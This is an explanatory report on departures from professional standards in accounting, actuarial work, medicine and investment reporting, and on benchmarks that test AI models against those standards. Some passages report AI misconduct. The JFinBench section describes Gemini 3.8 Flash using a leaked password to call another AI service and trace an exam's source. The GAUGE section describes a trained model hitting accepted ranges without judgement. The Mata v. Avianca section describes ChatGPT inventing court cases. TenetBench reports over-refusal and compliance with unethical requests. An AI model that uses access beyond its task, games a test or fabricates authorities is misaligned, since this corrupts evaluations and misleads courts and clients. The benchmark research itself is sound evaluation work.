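That presumption defeats most arguments from first principles. For example, the company that spent 4 million on a new machine before it could show that the project would work might argue that recording this spending as an expense hides a valuable project. But every company with a promising early project could make the same argument, and other companies record the expense. To justify a departure, management would have to identify something unusual about its own case.

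The French bank Société Générale made a well-known departure. In January 2008 it discovered a trader's enormous unauthorised positions, and after closing them it reported a net loss of €4.9 billion. Under the ordinary rules the loss belonged in 2008, but the bank put it in its 2007 accounts and disclosed the departure, arguing that fair presentation required it. Critics, including a member of the IASB, objected that the loss had plainly occurred in 2008. A model asked about such a case should explain the test and the arguments on each side, because the standard does not settle whether the facts are extreme enough to justify a departure.

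A company that departs from a requirement must name it, describe the treatment it calls for, explain why that treatment would have been misleading and give the departure's effect on each affected item for every period shown. A reader can then work out what the figures would have been without the departure. If the departure still affects the figures in later years, the company must repeat most of these disclosures. If the law prohibits the departure, the company follows the requirement and discloses the adjustments it thinks a fair presentation would need.

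Under paragraph 6D, however, a company cannot correct an inappropriate accounting policy just by describing it in a note.

### Deviation in actuarial work and medicine

Disclosure achieves much more in American actuarial work, where an actuary who deviates materially from a standard can still comply with it by stating the nature, rationale and effect of the deviation, as the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD) explains. Section 4.4 of ASOP No. 41, the standard on actuarial communications, governs this disclosure. Suppose a standard says that an actuary "should" make a data check, but there is no time for it before a company is sold. The actuary's report must identify the missing check, explain why it was impractical and describe how it might have changed the result. A client who wants this left out is asking the actuary to breach the standard.

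The section number may change. The Actuarial Standards Board's *ASB Approves Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* announces a draft that expands the discussion of disclosures in section 4, with comments due by 1 June 2026.

In Australia, the Actuaries Institute's *Practice Guideline 1 General Actuarial Practice* (2020) also calls for disclosure of the nature, rationale and effect of a departure, but it allows departure on this basis only where the guidance uses "should". Where it uses "must", the actuary needs a stronger ground, such as a conflicting law. In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board directs actuaries who depart from either a "must" or a "should" to ASOP No. 41. A model that learned the American rule could therefore wrongly tell an Australian actuary that disclosure is enough to justify departing from a "must".

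Clinical guidelines leave room for individual patients because the panel that writes them never meets the patient. The guidelines themselves allow some apparent deviations. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline generally aims for a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) of 120 to 129 in treated patients, but allows more lenient targets for people who are very old or frail. A doctor who accepts 138 in a frail 88-year-old may therefore be following the guideline.

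Suppose a fit 60-year-old tolerates the treatment well but would rather accept a higher risk of stroke than take another tablet. The doctor can use the guideline to estimate that risk, but not to decide how much the patient should mind taking tablets. An informed adult may refuse, and the doctor should record the decision and the reason. By contrast, a doctor who ignores the target for every patient because it seems too strict would need evidence about patients in general.

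An AI system usually has much less information about the patient than the doctor does. It can give the standard's recommendation, ask about frailty or side effects, and identify what might justify departing from it, but a two-line description of a patient is a poor basis for recommending a departure.

### Judgement within a rule

A rule can leave a choice open without permitting departure. IAS 19 bases the pension discount rate on high-quality corporate bonds but does not say which credit ratings qualify. After the financial crisis, fewer bonds had the top two ratings, and someone asked the committee that interprets IFRS whether lower-rated bonds could qualify. In November 2013 the committee declined to name a minimum rating, but it said that "high quality" is an absolute standard, so a company can't lower it merely because good bonds have become scarce.

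Two companies might therefore choose slightly different sets of bonds and arrive at rates of 4% and 4.2%. The first would value a payment of 1,000,000 due in 20 years at 456,387, and the second would value it at about 439,000. Both could comply, provided each disclosed its significant judgements and showed how sensitive the liability was to the rate. The standard allows a range of rates, but a company that used its expected investment return of 7% would break the rule.

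### When no standard applies

When no IFRS standard covers a transaction, paragraph 10 of IAS 8 requires management to develop a policy that gives relevant and reliable information. Under paragraph 11, management must first consider IFRS requirements on similar issues, and then the definitions and concepts in the IASB's Conceptual Framework, which sets out the general ideas behind the standards. Under paragraph 12, management may also consider recent rules from other standards bodies with a similar framework, accounting literature and accepted industry practice, if they do not conflict with the IFRS sources.

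In January 2019, the interpretations committee considered a company that disputes a tax other than income tax and expects to win. To avoid possible penalties, the company deposits the disputed amount with the tax authority while the dispute continues. The committee found no IFRS standard that dealt with a question similar to whether this deposit is an asset, so it used the general definition of an asset in the Conceptual Framework. The company will either get the money back or use it to pay the tax, so the deposit gives it a right to future benefits and is an asset. The committee then noted that IFRS rules on monetary assets might help, by analogy, with how to measure and present it.

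A company that uses IFRS may consider an American accounting rule if no IFRS standard covers the subject and the rule does not conflict with more authoritative sources. It must then apply the resulting policy consistently to similar transactions. A model would be wrong to apply the American rule on development spending to such a company, because IAS 38 already covers that subject.

If no Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) covers a task, an actuary may consider related standards but does not have to. The Actuarial Standards Board warns against applying a standard beyond its stated scope, so a model should not use the nearest ASOP to answer a question that ASOP does not cover. Models do not handle such gaps well. In AusClinBench, they gave a directive in 82% of answers to questions on which the guideline gave none.

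CFA Institute acknowledges that "no finite set of requirements" can cover every situation, and it makes firms that follow the GIPS standards responsible for adding information to their reports when appropriate. Where no specific rule applies, a firm still can't add whatever makes its record look better, because any extra figures it labels as supplemental information must relate directly to the strategy and must not contradict the required figures.

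### When two authorities conflict

GIPS provision 1.A.6 requires a firm to comply with all laws and regulations on how it calculates and presents performance. For American advisers, these include the SEC's Marketing Rule, which governs their advertisements and which they have had to follow since 4 November 2022. CFA Institute's *Reconciling the GIPS® Standards and the SEC Marketing Rule* (2022), a white paper revised in September 2023, compares the rule with the GIPS standards. The paper is not authoritative GIPS guidance, and a firm would also have to check whether the SEC's position has changed since the revision.

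A firm can satisfy both sets of rules in most cases where they differ, so an AI system that reported a conflict at every difference would usually be wrong. The GIPS standards require firms to deduct trading costs from gross returns, while the SEC allows but does not require it, so a firm that deducts them complies with both. The SEC requires an advertisement that shows gross returns to show net returns (after fees) with equal prominence. The GIPS standards generally only recommend showing both, so the firm can follow the SEC's rule.

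The GIPS standards and SEC rules can conflict over how much of a firm's record to show. Suppose a firm has existed for 20 years but claims GIPS compliance only for the last seven. Its GIPS report may generally include only those seven years. Except for private funds, the SEC requires most advertisements to show returns for one, five and ten years if the record is that long. A GIPS report usually counts as an advertisement, so the firm would have to show three more years of returns than the GIPS standards allow.

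The difference can matter to a client. If the firm earned 8% a year in the seven compliant years and 2% a year in the three before them, its ten-year annual return is:

(1.08⁷ × 1.02³)^(1/10) − 1 = 6.2%

CFA Institute gives the firm two options. It can put the ten-year figure in the GIPS report and disclose how the law conflicts with the GIPS standards, as provision 4.C.27 requires for this type of report. Or it can put the figure elsewhere in the same advertisement and leave the report unchanged.

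Standards sometimes conflict with no rule for which one takes precedence. When two ASOPs appear incompatible and neither specifies which governs, the actuary has to use judgement and can ask the ABCD for confidential guidance. No higher authority decides between the American and European blood pressure guidelines, so a model should name both and say which one the doctor's country or hospital uses, if it has that information.

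### How much professionals disagree

Company valuation shows how far professionals can differ when no rule fixes the answer. An analyst forecasts a company's cash flows and discounts them to estimate what a share is worth. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how well one professional's model would score if another professional's model of the same company were the answer key. They used 137 spreadsheets covering 65 companies, drawn from 1,001 that analysts had built for commercial work.

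Each score was the share of up to nine quantities that fell within a set tolerance, such as 10% for the share price. The median score across 108 comparisons was 0.33. Even when the tolerances were four times as wide, a third of the comparisons scored below 0.70. The table shows how often the models agreed on five of the quantities.

| Quantity | Agreement at the standard tolerance | Agreement at three times the tolerance |
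|---|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Share price | 24% | 53% |
| Discount rate | 13% | 56% |

Agreement was highest for the risk-free rate, which analysts can largely read from the market, and lowest for the discount rate, which depends on several judgements about the company. The median difference in the discount rate was 1.47 percentage points. If a company's cash flow will be 100 next year and then grow by 2% a year forever, the company is worth 100 / (0.08 − 0.02), or 1,667, at a discount rate of 8%. Raising the rate by 1.47 points, to 9.47%, reduces that value by about 20%, to 1,339.

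Some of the disagreement could come from markets moving between one analyst's work and another's. The median score was still 0.33 when Lu and colleagues compared only models built from the same year's accounts, though even those models may have been built months apart. The results also do not show that all the analysts were right, since some of the spreadsheets may be poor.

### Scoring judgement against a range

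Lu and colleagues used the collection to build GAUGE, a test in which an AI agent receives three years of a company's accounts and must produce a full valuation. Code checks the parts with definite answers, such as whether the balance sheet balances. A serious structural failure limits the total score. One spreadsheet passed 96% of its checks but could score at most 40 out of 100 because its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years.

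GAUGE compares an agent's discount rate with a range of rates that professionals use. Suppose the analyst who built the reference model used 9%, and the middle 80% of rates in that industry run from 7% to 11%. GAUGE extends the analyst's figure by 3.74 points in each direction, then keeps only the part that overlaps with the industry range. An agent gets full credit for a rate between 7% and 11%, and partial credit for one between 5% and 13%.

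This is fairer than requiring 9%, but it still misjudges some values. On companies left out of the calibration, the industry ranges rejected about 19% of real professional values and accepted about a third of the values that the researchers had shifted by twice the typical disagreement between analysts. GAUGE applies ranges of practice to only two of its 56 criteria. It still grades the forecast profit margin against one analyst's hidden figure, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own argument. For 23 criteria, including whether the revenue forecast reflects what drives the business, another AI model grades from written instructions.

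The scores separate experienced people from beginners. Twelve senior analysts averaged 88.3, 18 junior analysts 66.0 and 25 finance students 43.2. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 24 agents in the July 2026 results, with 53.4, but every senior analyst scored higher. It passed 93% of the mechanical criteria but only 78% of those that needed judgement, while the senior analysts passed 92.5% and 88.9%. The agents had at most 30 minutes per task, while people typically took more than three hours, so the comparison does not show what the agents could do with more time.

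An agent can also learn to give answers within the accepted range without learning to judge which one suits the case. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on successful attempts, its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, but its score for assumptions fell by 4.9 and its overall score hardly changed. A model that always chose the industry's middle discount rate would often get full credit, even for a company with unusual risks. A grader therefore has to examine the reasons for a number as well as the number.

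### When one answer key is legitimate

A single answer key is legitimate when the rule fixes the answer and the question supplies every fact the answer depends on. "May a firm that claims GIPS compliance annualise a 4% quarterly return in its GIPS report?" has one answer. Provision 2.A.10 allows two methods of recording interest on cash, so "How should a firm record interest on cash?" has two answers unless the question also gives the firm's policy.

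An answer key can fix some parts of an answer and leave others open. For the IFRS pension, it could allow any discount rate that a reasonable set of high-quality bonds supports, rule out 7%, and include the requirement that the company disclose its judgement. For the tax deposit, it could test whether the model established that no standard applied and then used the sources in the right order. A model that confidently cited one paragraph number would fail, even if its accounting was sensible.

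Observed practice is a fair guide only where the rules leave a choice. If a survey found that 40% of GIPS firms annualised their part-year returns, a grader based on practice might accept 16.99% for the quarter that returned 4%. But those firms would all be breaking provision 2.A.12, and so would a firm that followed a model trained to give the same answer.

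## Testing models against professional standards

Researchers test models against professional standards in three main ways, illustrated here with the 4% quarterly return. In an exam, they ask the model whether a firm that claims GIPS compliance may annualise the return, and a marker compares the answer with a key. In a document check, they give the model provision 2.A.12 and a page from a firm's report that shows 16.99%, and ask whether the page complies. In a conflicting-request test, a user asks the model to write a sentence for the report that gives the quarter's return as an annual figure, and the researchers record whether the model writes it.

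A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the others. A model could pass an exam on a rule and still write a sentence that breaks it, because the request doesn't mention any rule. In a document check, the model doesn't have to remember the provision, but it has to work out whether the provision applies to a page that may be about something else.

### The CFA exams

CFA Institute qualifies investment professionals through three levels of exams. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 980 mock questions: 540 at Level I, 176 at Level II and 264 at Level III. Half of the Level III questions require a written answer, and all other questions across the three levels offer three options. All six reasoning models from 2025 passed every level. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% at Level I (the abstract mistakenly lists this as a Level II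 score), and GPT-5 scored 94.3% at Level II.

The table counts the wrong answers of these six models in four groups of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Quantitative methods, Level II (12 questions) | Ethics, Level II (24) | Ethics, Level III (12) | Performance measurement, Level III (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
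| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 0 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 7 |

The models made almost no mistakes in quantitative methods. At Level II, four of them missed 17% to 21% of the ethics questions, and the other two missed 46%. Those two still passed, because the pass mark that Patel and colleagues took from earlier research requires only half the answers in each topic to be right.

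These percentages come from very few questions. For a model that misses 4 of 24, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 7% to 36%. The 24 questions also belong to only six case studies, so one misunderstood case could produce several errors. Ethics was not always the weakest subject. Gemini 3.0 Pro got every Level III ethics question right but missed 8 of the 12 on performance measurement. That topic is the closest to the GIPS standards, but Patel and colleagues do not report how many of the 12 questions, if any, covered GIPS.

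A multiple-choice score also includes lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among three options on the rest, its expected score is:

k + (1 − k)/3

For GPT-5, which answered 20 of 24 questions correctly (83.3%), this gives k = 75%. For Grok 4, which answered 13 of 24 correctly, it gives 31%. These figures are rough because models rarely guess at random, but they show how much a three-option exam can overstate a weak candidate's knowledge.

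### Rules and judgement in the ethics questions

An ethics question can test whether a model knows a codified rule, whether it can judge the facts, or both. Patel and colleagues include an example that GPT-5 got wrong. In it, an airline analyst and the analyst's supervisor build a portfolio model for their own use. Their employer's research director reviews the model and decides it does not meet the firm's needs. The two then sell it to a pension manager and tell their employer about the sale. The candidate has to decide whether either of them broke CFA Institute's standards of conduct.

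According to the answer key, neither did. GPT-5 answered that both did, because they had not obtained written consent before accepting the money. In GPT-5's paraphrase, Standard IV(B) requires such consent for outside pay that could create a conflict with the employer's interests.

The consent requirement is codified, since CFA Institute could have required only notice. But no rule settles whether selling a model that the employer had turned down could create a conflict of interest. That is a judgement about the facts, and a cautious compliance officer might well have advised the analyst to get written consent. The key's explanation relies on a different standard, IV(A), and does not mention IV(B). GPT-5's answer may be wrong, but that would be a different kind of mistake from giving three years for the five-year GIPS requirement.

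The 17% to 21% therefore doesn't measure how often models get codified rules wrong. Patel and colleagues could have learned more by asking the questions again with the relevant standards in the prompt, as AusClinBench does with Australian rules. That would have separated failures to recall a standard from the other errors, which might be failures to apply it or the result of an answer key that other professionals would dispute.

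Answer keys can be doubtful on derived questions too. GPT-5 lost a mark on Modigliani and Miller's theory that, without taxes, a company's mix of debt and shares does not affect its value. If a company's overall cost of capital is 10% and half its finance is debt at 5%, its shareholders must require 15%, because 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%. GPT-5 chose the statement that the rise in the cost of equity exactly offsets the greater use of cheaper debt, but the key gives the statement that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases. Both are true in the theory, so the mark depended on which the examiner preferred. As models approach full marks, questions like this will probably make up a growing share of their remaining errors.

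### Japanese exams from 2026

A model may also do well on an exam because it saw the questions in training. *JFinBench* reduces this risk by using exams from May to August 2026, after the training cutoff of every tested model whose developer reports one. It contains 321 questions from six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. Each prompt gives the date of the law the model should apply.

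The table gives results from about October 2026 for six of the 12 models. The overall score is the average across all six exams, and the last column is each model's best overall score when it could use a computer terminal and the web.

| Model | Public accountant exam | Tax accountant exam | Advanced bookkeeping (Nissho) | Overall | Overall with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
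| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 73.7% | 96.9% | 93.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.5% | 60.7% | 98.2% | 88.8% | 94.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 48.1% | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 54.8% | 25.5% | 74.8% | 58.2% | 75.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 56.6% | 23.6% | 80.4% | 57.7% | 87.6% |

Every model did much worse on tax than on bookkeeping. Most of the bookkeeping questions ask for a calculated amount, while the tax exam also requires candidates to set out what the statutes provide. Missing knowledge was the most common cause of failure across the 12 models, and arithmetic errors were rare. Models often described the purpose of a provision correctly but could not reproduce its list of requirements. This is a serious weakness on codified questions, because the outcome of a case usually depends on those requirements.

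It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the law, because the tax exam also differs from the others in format. It has no multiple-choice questions, and more than half of its answers are essays, which another model graded. Its answer key comes from a private exam school rather than the tax authorities.

Tools helped weaker models most. GLM 5.3 Flash gained almost 30 points, and the gap between the best proprietary model and the best model with downloadable weights fell from 12.4 points to 4.4. Scores also depended on the agent program, the software that lets a model run commands and browse. Claude Fable 5 scored 96.4% with a general-purpose program but 91.9% with Anthropic's Claude Code, which was lower than its score without tools. The table uses each model's best program, so someone who picked one program in advance could get lower scores.

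Neither JFinBench nor the CFA study includes an actuarial exam. Good results in bookkeeping may not carry over to the ASOPs, which leave much more to the actuary's judgement.

### A set of rules that had moved

The JFinBench question on which a model cited outdated article numbers from memory comes from the public accountant exam. Candidates must pick the correct pair from four statements about Japanese company accounts. Two of the statements depend on rules that changed in March 2026, when an amendment merged the regulations on interim consolidated accounts into the main regulations on consolidated accounts and renumbered them. Without tools, Claude Fable 5 chose the wrong pair in two runs and gave no answer in the third.

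With tools, the model requested each set of rules from the government's online statute database as it stood on 1 April 2026, the date in the question. For the interim regulations, the database returned a version from April 2024. The model searched that text for the type of interim accounts in the question and found nothing. It then searched the main regulations, where the term appeared 44 times, and concluded that the two sets of rules had merged. The first article of the merged regulations settled both statements. The model answered correctly after 17 steps and 39 minutes, and it was also right in two further runs.

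The old regulations were a genuine legal text from an official source, and the model had requested them for the right date. A simpler system could easily have answered from them. The clue was a term in the question that the document should have defined but did not contain.

Web access can also undermine an exam, because the answers may be online. The researchers told the models not to use answer keys and had another model check the record of every attempt. They gave eight of the 11,556 attempts in the main set a score of zero because the answer matched one that had appeared in a search result. The model had not searched for a key in any of the eight.

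In some early trial runs, which do not count towards the results, the researchers accidentally left out an image that one tax question needed and left in a password for a service that gives access to other AI models. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the password and made 59 calls to the service, including one to find out which earlier exam the question came from. Nobody had prohibited this, but a score from such a run would not have measured how well Gemini 3.8 Flash could answer tax questions on its own.

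### Errors in company filings

American companies file their accounts with the SEC in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with a tag from an official list of accounting concepts. A company can report the right amount but choose the wrong tag, such as the one for cash and cash equivalents when the figure covers only cash. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,102 questions built from 218 filings with errors of this kind. The answers come from messages that the industry's Data Quality Committee issued between 2020 and 2024 under its published checking rules.

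The test has three tasks, which Wang and colleagues gave to 13 models.

| Task | Questions | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the wrong tags in a filing | 330 | DeepSeek-V3 | Found at least one wrong tag in 12.4% of questions |
| Choose which of three structural errors links two items | 440 | GPT-4o | 91.8% correct |
| Extract a reported figure and calculate what it should be | 332 | Fin-o1-14B | 13.9% correct |

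GPT-4o was good at naming an error when the question pointed to it, but it found a wrong tag by itself in only 9.1% of questions. Finding errors is the more important skill for an auditor, because nobody tells the auditor in advance where they are.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are not a guide to current models. Some scores also reflect the test set-up more than knowledge of accounting. Fin-o1-14B came first in the calculation task but scored 0% in the other two. Guessing would get about a third of the three-option questions right, so a score of zero suggests the model gave no usable answers. Wang and colleagues limited every answer to 512 tokens (words or word fragments), which leaves little room for a model that writes out its reasoning first. Even in the calculation task, 71% of Fin-o1-14B's answers were not in the required format.

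The test's labels are a strength because they come from written rules with definite results. But every question comes from an error message, so the test contains no correct filings, and a model that reported an error in every filing would never lose marks for a false alarm. Software can also apply the committee's rules directly, so a company that only wants to find these errors doesn't need a language model.

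### IFRS checks with labels from models

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a task that is harder to automate. It pairs paragraphs from IFRS standards with paragraphs from the accounts of 329 mostly Canadian companies, giving 19,998 labelled pairs. A pair is labelled "complied" if the company's paragraph satisfies the requirement, "not complied" if the requirement is relevant but the paragraph alone doesn't satisfy it, and "not applicable" if the requirement concerns another subject, as when a rule on leases is paired with a note about revenue.

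GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled every pair. They agreed on 11,161 pairs, and their shared answer became the label without any human check. Junior IFRS analysts, supervised by two senior specialists, labelled 8,837 pairs on which the models had disagreed.

Matching the unanimous labels shows only that a new model answers as the three older models did. If 10% of those labels are wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score 90%, while one that repeated all the older models' mistakes would score 100%. Unanimity would be strong evidence that a label is correct if models made their mistakes independently, but in the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Nobody knows how many of the 11,161 labels are wrong, and Akasukpe and colleagues describe scores on them as agreement rather than accuracy.

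Such labels can still be useful for training. Akasukpe and colleagues trained a search program to match rules with disclosures, once with 4,930 pairs that the models had labelled unanimously and once with 1,616 that people had labelled. They found no clear difference in how well the two versions searched. But a flawed label does less harm among thousands of training examples than in an answer key, where it causes a correct answer to be marked wrong.

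The human labels are better evidence, but they are far from certain. Most come from a single analyst. All three analysts labelled 161 difficult pairs; they agreed on 81, split two to one on 75 and gave three different answers on five.

On the disputed pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human labels 73.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 67.2% and GPT-4.1 18.3%. The analysts labelled 6,529 of the 8,837 pairs "not applicable", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 73.9%, slightly more than Gemini. Akasukpe and colleagues also trained a classifier on the human labels, using the three models' answers and the text of each pair, and it reached 82.4%.

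GPT-4.1's score is so low because it answered "not complied" on 95.5% of the disputed pairs. It did much better on the whole collection, since the disputed pairs exclude every case where all three models agreed. A majority vote was right 64.1% of the time, less often than Gemini or Claude alone, because GPT-4.1's bias could decide the result.

A paragraph can be labelled "not complied" even if the company broke no rule, because the required information may be in another paragraph or the rule may not have been in force. The benchmark includes 1,226 pairs from IFRS 18 and labels 373 of them "not complied", although the accounts cover financial years from 2022 to 2025, when the standard was not yet mandatory and applied only to companies that had adopted it early. The labels show whether a requirement fits the subject of a paragraph, regardless of its effective date. The benchmark also leaves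 out every standard with an IAS number, including IAS 19 on pensions and IAS 38 on development spending.

*Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2023) describes an older, very small test in which all the labels came from practising auditors. Auditors at PwC had checked real company reports against 100 IFRS requirements and 120 requirements from German accounting law. GPT-4, the best overall of the six models tested, had an average F1 score of 71.65% on the IFRS requirements. But the auditors had answered "no" to 82 of those 100, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher. Auditors' labels make a test more trustworthy, but its scores still mean little unless they are compared with the score of a simple strategy like this one.

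### Requests that conflict with a code

In exams and document checks, it is clear to the model that the question is about compliance, but in ordinary work a user may simply ask for a piece of writing. For *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) generated 3,433 requests that each conflict with a clause in one of 15 Russian-language codes of professional ethics for accountants, auditors, lawyers, doctors, CFA charterholders and others. Each is paired with a legitimate request involving the same people and circumstances. For GIPS, one request in such a pair might ask the model to write that a firm complies "except for" one requirement, which provision 1.A.8 prohibits. The other might ask for the compliance statement of a firm that meets every requirement.

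Each conflicting request needs a twin because a model that refused everything would never break a code. Anichkov and colleagues tested 14 settings, each a model with its reasoning turned off or at its lowest level, on 279 of the conflicting requests and their twins. Eleven of the 14 settings produced conflicting text for more than 60% of the conflicting requests. The figure across all settings was 67%, and most of the conflicting answers included no warning.

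The table shows how seven of the settings avoided a conflict. The first column of figures is the sum of the next two.

| Model | Avoided the conflict | By refusing | By answering within the code | Refused the legitimate twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9% | 66.3% | 18.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.7% | 49.1% | 22.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.9% | 41.2% | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.5% | 25.8% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
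| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 28.7% | 11.5% | 17.2% | 0.7% |
| YandexGPT 5.1 | 24.0% | 7.5% | 16.5% | 0.4% |
| GigaChat 3.1 | 18.3% | 6.8% | 11.5% | 0.4% |

The models differed mainly in how often they refused. Anichkov and colleagues accept that their ranking measures caution more than broad conformity with a code. But the models were mostly cautious about the right requests. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the conflicting requests but only seven of the twins. Far fewer answers offered an acceptable version of the text, which may be what is most useful to a professional.

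Of 551 answers that warned the user without refusing, 400 still contained text that conflicted with professional standards, so a warning was a poor sign of compliance. An accountant who received one of those 400 answers would have a draft that broke the code, along with a warning.

Models did best when a clause protected confidential information, avoiding a conflict in 61% of answers compared with 28% with other clauses. This may be because developers already train models to protect privacy. The 11 weaker settings also did better with prohibitions (29%) than with duties to do something (14%). For example, if a code requires a client's statement to list each item separately, a request to combine them looks like ordinary editing, and the model has to know the rule to notice what is missing.

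Anichkov and colleagues found that two models did worse with reasoning turned on. Qwen3.6-27B's rate of avoiding a conflict with professional standards fell from 71% to 53% on 70 requests, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's fell from 64% to 42% on 69. Both models refused about half as often. Many of their refusals became conflicting answers with a warning, so the models still detected a problem.

The test can't show why a model failed, because the prompt contained only the request and not the clause. The model may never have learned the Russian notaries' code, or it may have learned the rule but not connected it with the task. Rerunning the requests with the clause in the prompt would help separate these explanations. Some failures also matter less than others, because five of the 15 codes are only advisory. A test of written answers can cover only part of a code. Anichkov and colleagues judged that text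 alone could breach about one in five clauses in a sample of 745.

### Swapping the clause

Another model, built on Qwen3.6-27B, judged all the answers in TenetBench. It received the clause, the circumstances, the request and the answer, and decided whether the answer conflicted with the clause. Such a judge might instead react to anything that sounds unethical, and readers could then learn little about professional codes from its verdicts.

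Anichkov and colleagues checked this with 300 answers that the judge had found in breach. They kept each answer the same but replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge reversed 91.3% of its verdicts, so it was mostly responding to the clause and not just to the tone of the answer. When the new clause came from the same code, the judge reversed only 68.7%. Part of this drop is justified, because neighbouring clauses overlap. A human reader checked a sample of 30 same-code swaps and found that the new clause still applied in nine.

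A judge that follows a clause can still misread it, so the researchers also compared its verdicts with people's. Specialists labelled 1,860 answers after the researchers had finalised the judge's instructions, so nobody could adjust the judge to match the labels. Agreement between the judge and the specialists on whether answers to the conflicting requests broke the clause was 0.915, on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. All three specialists gave the same label for 75% of the answers.

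The judge failed other checks that the researchers had set in advance. It was supposed to quote the offending words from each answer, but for breaches of prohibitions its quotations matched the answers exactly only 62% of the time, mostly because it dropped formatting or shortened the passage. It also relied on two notes that described how each request was meant to threaten the clause. Removing them changed a net 6% of verdicts to "no breach", three times the limit the researchers had set. The specialists saw the same notes, so the notes may partly explain why they agreed with the judge.

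The judge also found a breach in 17% of the answers to the twins, and 16 twins led to a breach in every setting. Some of these supposedly legitimate requests probably invited a breach.

### Exact matching and model judges

In exact-match scoring, a program compares the model's answer with an answer key. This suits codified questions with one short answer, such as a number of days or a paragraph number. Anyone who repeats the marking will get the same result. But the method can give a formatting mistake the same score as ignorance, as FinAuditing's scores of zero suggest, and it cannot penalise an invented reason.

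A model judge can grade a whole explanation, but it may give higher scores for the wrong reasons, such as length. Patel and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to grade the written CFA answers. When they told Gemini 3.0 Pro to reason step by step, its score on the written questions rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while its score on the Level III multiple-choice questions fell from 81.8% to 80.3%. The reasoning may have improved the written answers, or o4-mini may have scored them higher because they were longer, as model judges tend to do. No qualified human graded the same answers to determine which explanation was right.

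A second judge can reveal some of these problems. For JFinBench, GPT-5.1 graded the answers that were not multiple choice, and Claude Opus 5.5 then regraded one full set of them. No model's overall score changed by more than 1.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same. This supports the ranking, but two judges that make the same mistakes would also agree. The clause swap is a different test because the researchers know in advance how most verdicts should change. Akasukpe and colleagues could apply it to their IFRS labels by replacing a requirement on leases with one on insurance and checking whether the label changes to "not applicable".

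Some tests, such as GAUGE, use both methods. For a codified question, a program could check the answer and the paragraph number. A judge given the provision and its documented rationale could then read the explanation.

The judge's instructions matter as much as the choice of judge. In JFinBench, the judge compares each tax essay with a list of points from the answer key. It ignores missing article numbers and deducts nothing for a false statement unless the statement contradicts one of those points. A candidate could list every requirement of a tax provision correctly, invent the legislature's reason for it and still get full marks.

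## Failures in professional use, and who is responsible

Most confirmed AI failures in professional work are false citations in court, probably because a lawyer's opponents have good reason to look up the cases the lawyer cites, and courts publish many of their decisions. There is much less evidence about errors in accounts, actuarial valuations and medical records, but those errors would also be harder to find.

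### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known early case began when a serving cart injured Roberto Mata's knee on an Avianca flight. An international treaty gives passengers two years to sue, and Mata had taken longer. One of Mata's lawyers asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it invented some. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that Mata's brief cited seven nonexistent cases. The brief named a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, on the panel that supposedly decided one of them.

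Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases that Mata's lawyers had cited. When the court asked for copies, Mata's lawyers filed texts of them that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeals courts now quote that line to other lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

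### The number of court decisions

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI. It grew from about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

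Charlotin's 2,334 entries include punishments, but also warnings, orders to explain a citation, and a few decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Only about a fifth of all the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. Where an entry gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000, although some of these sums were the other side's legal fees.

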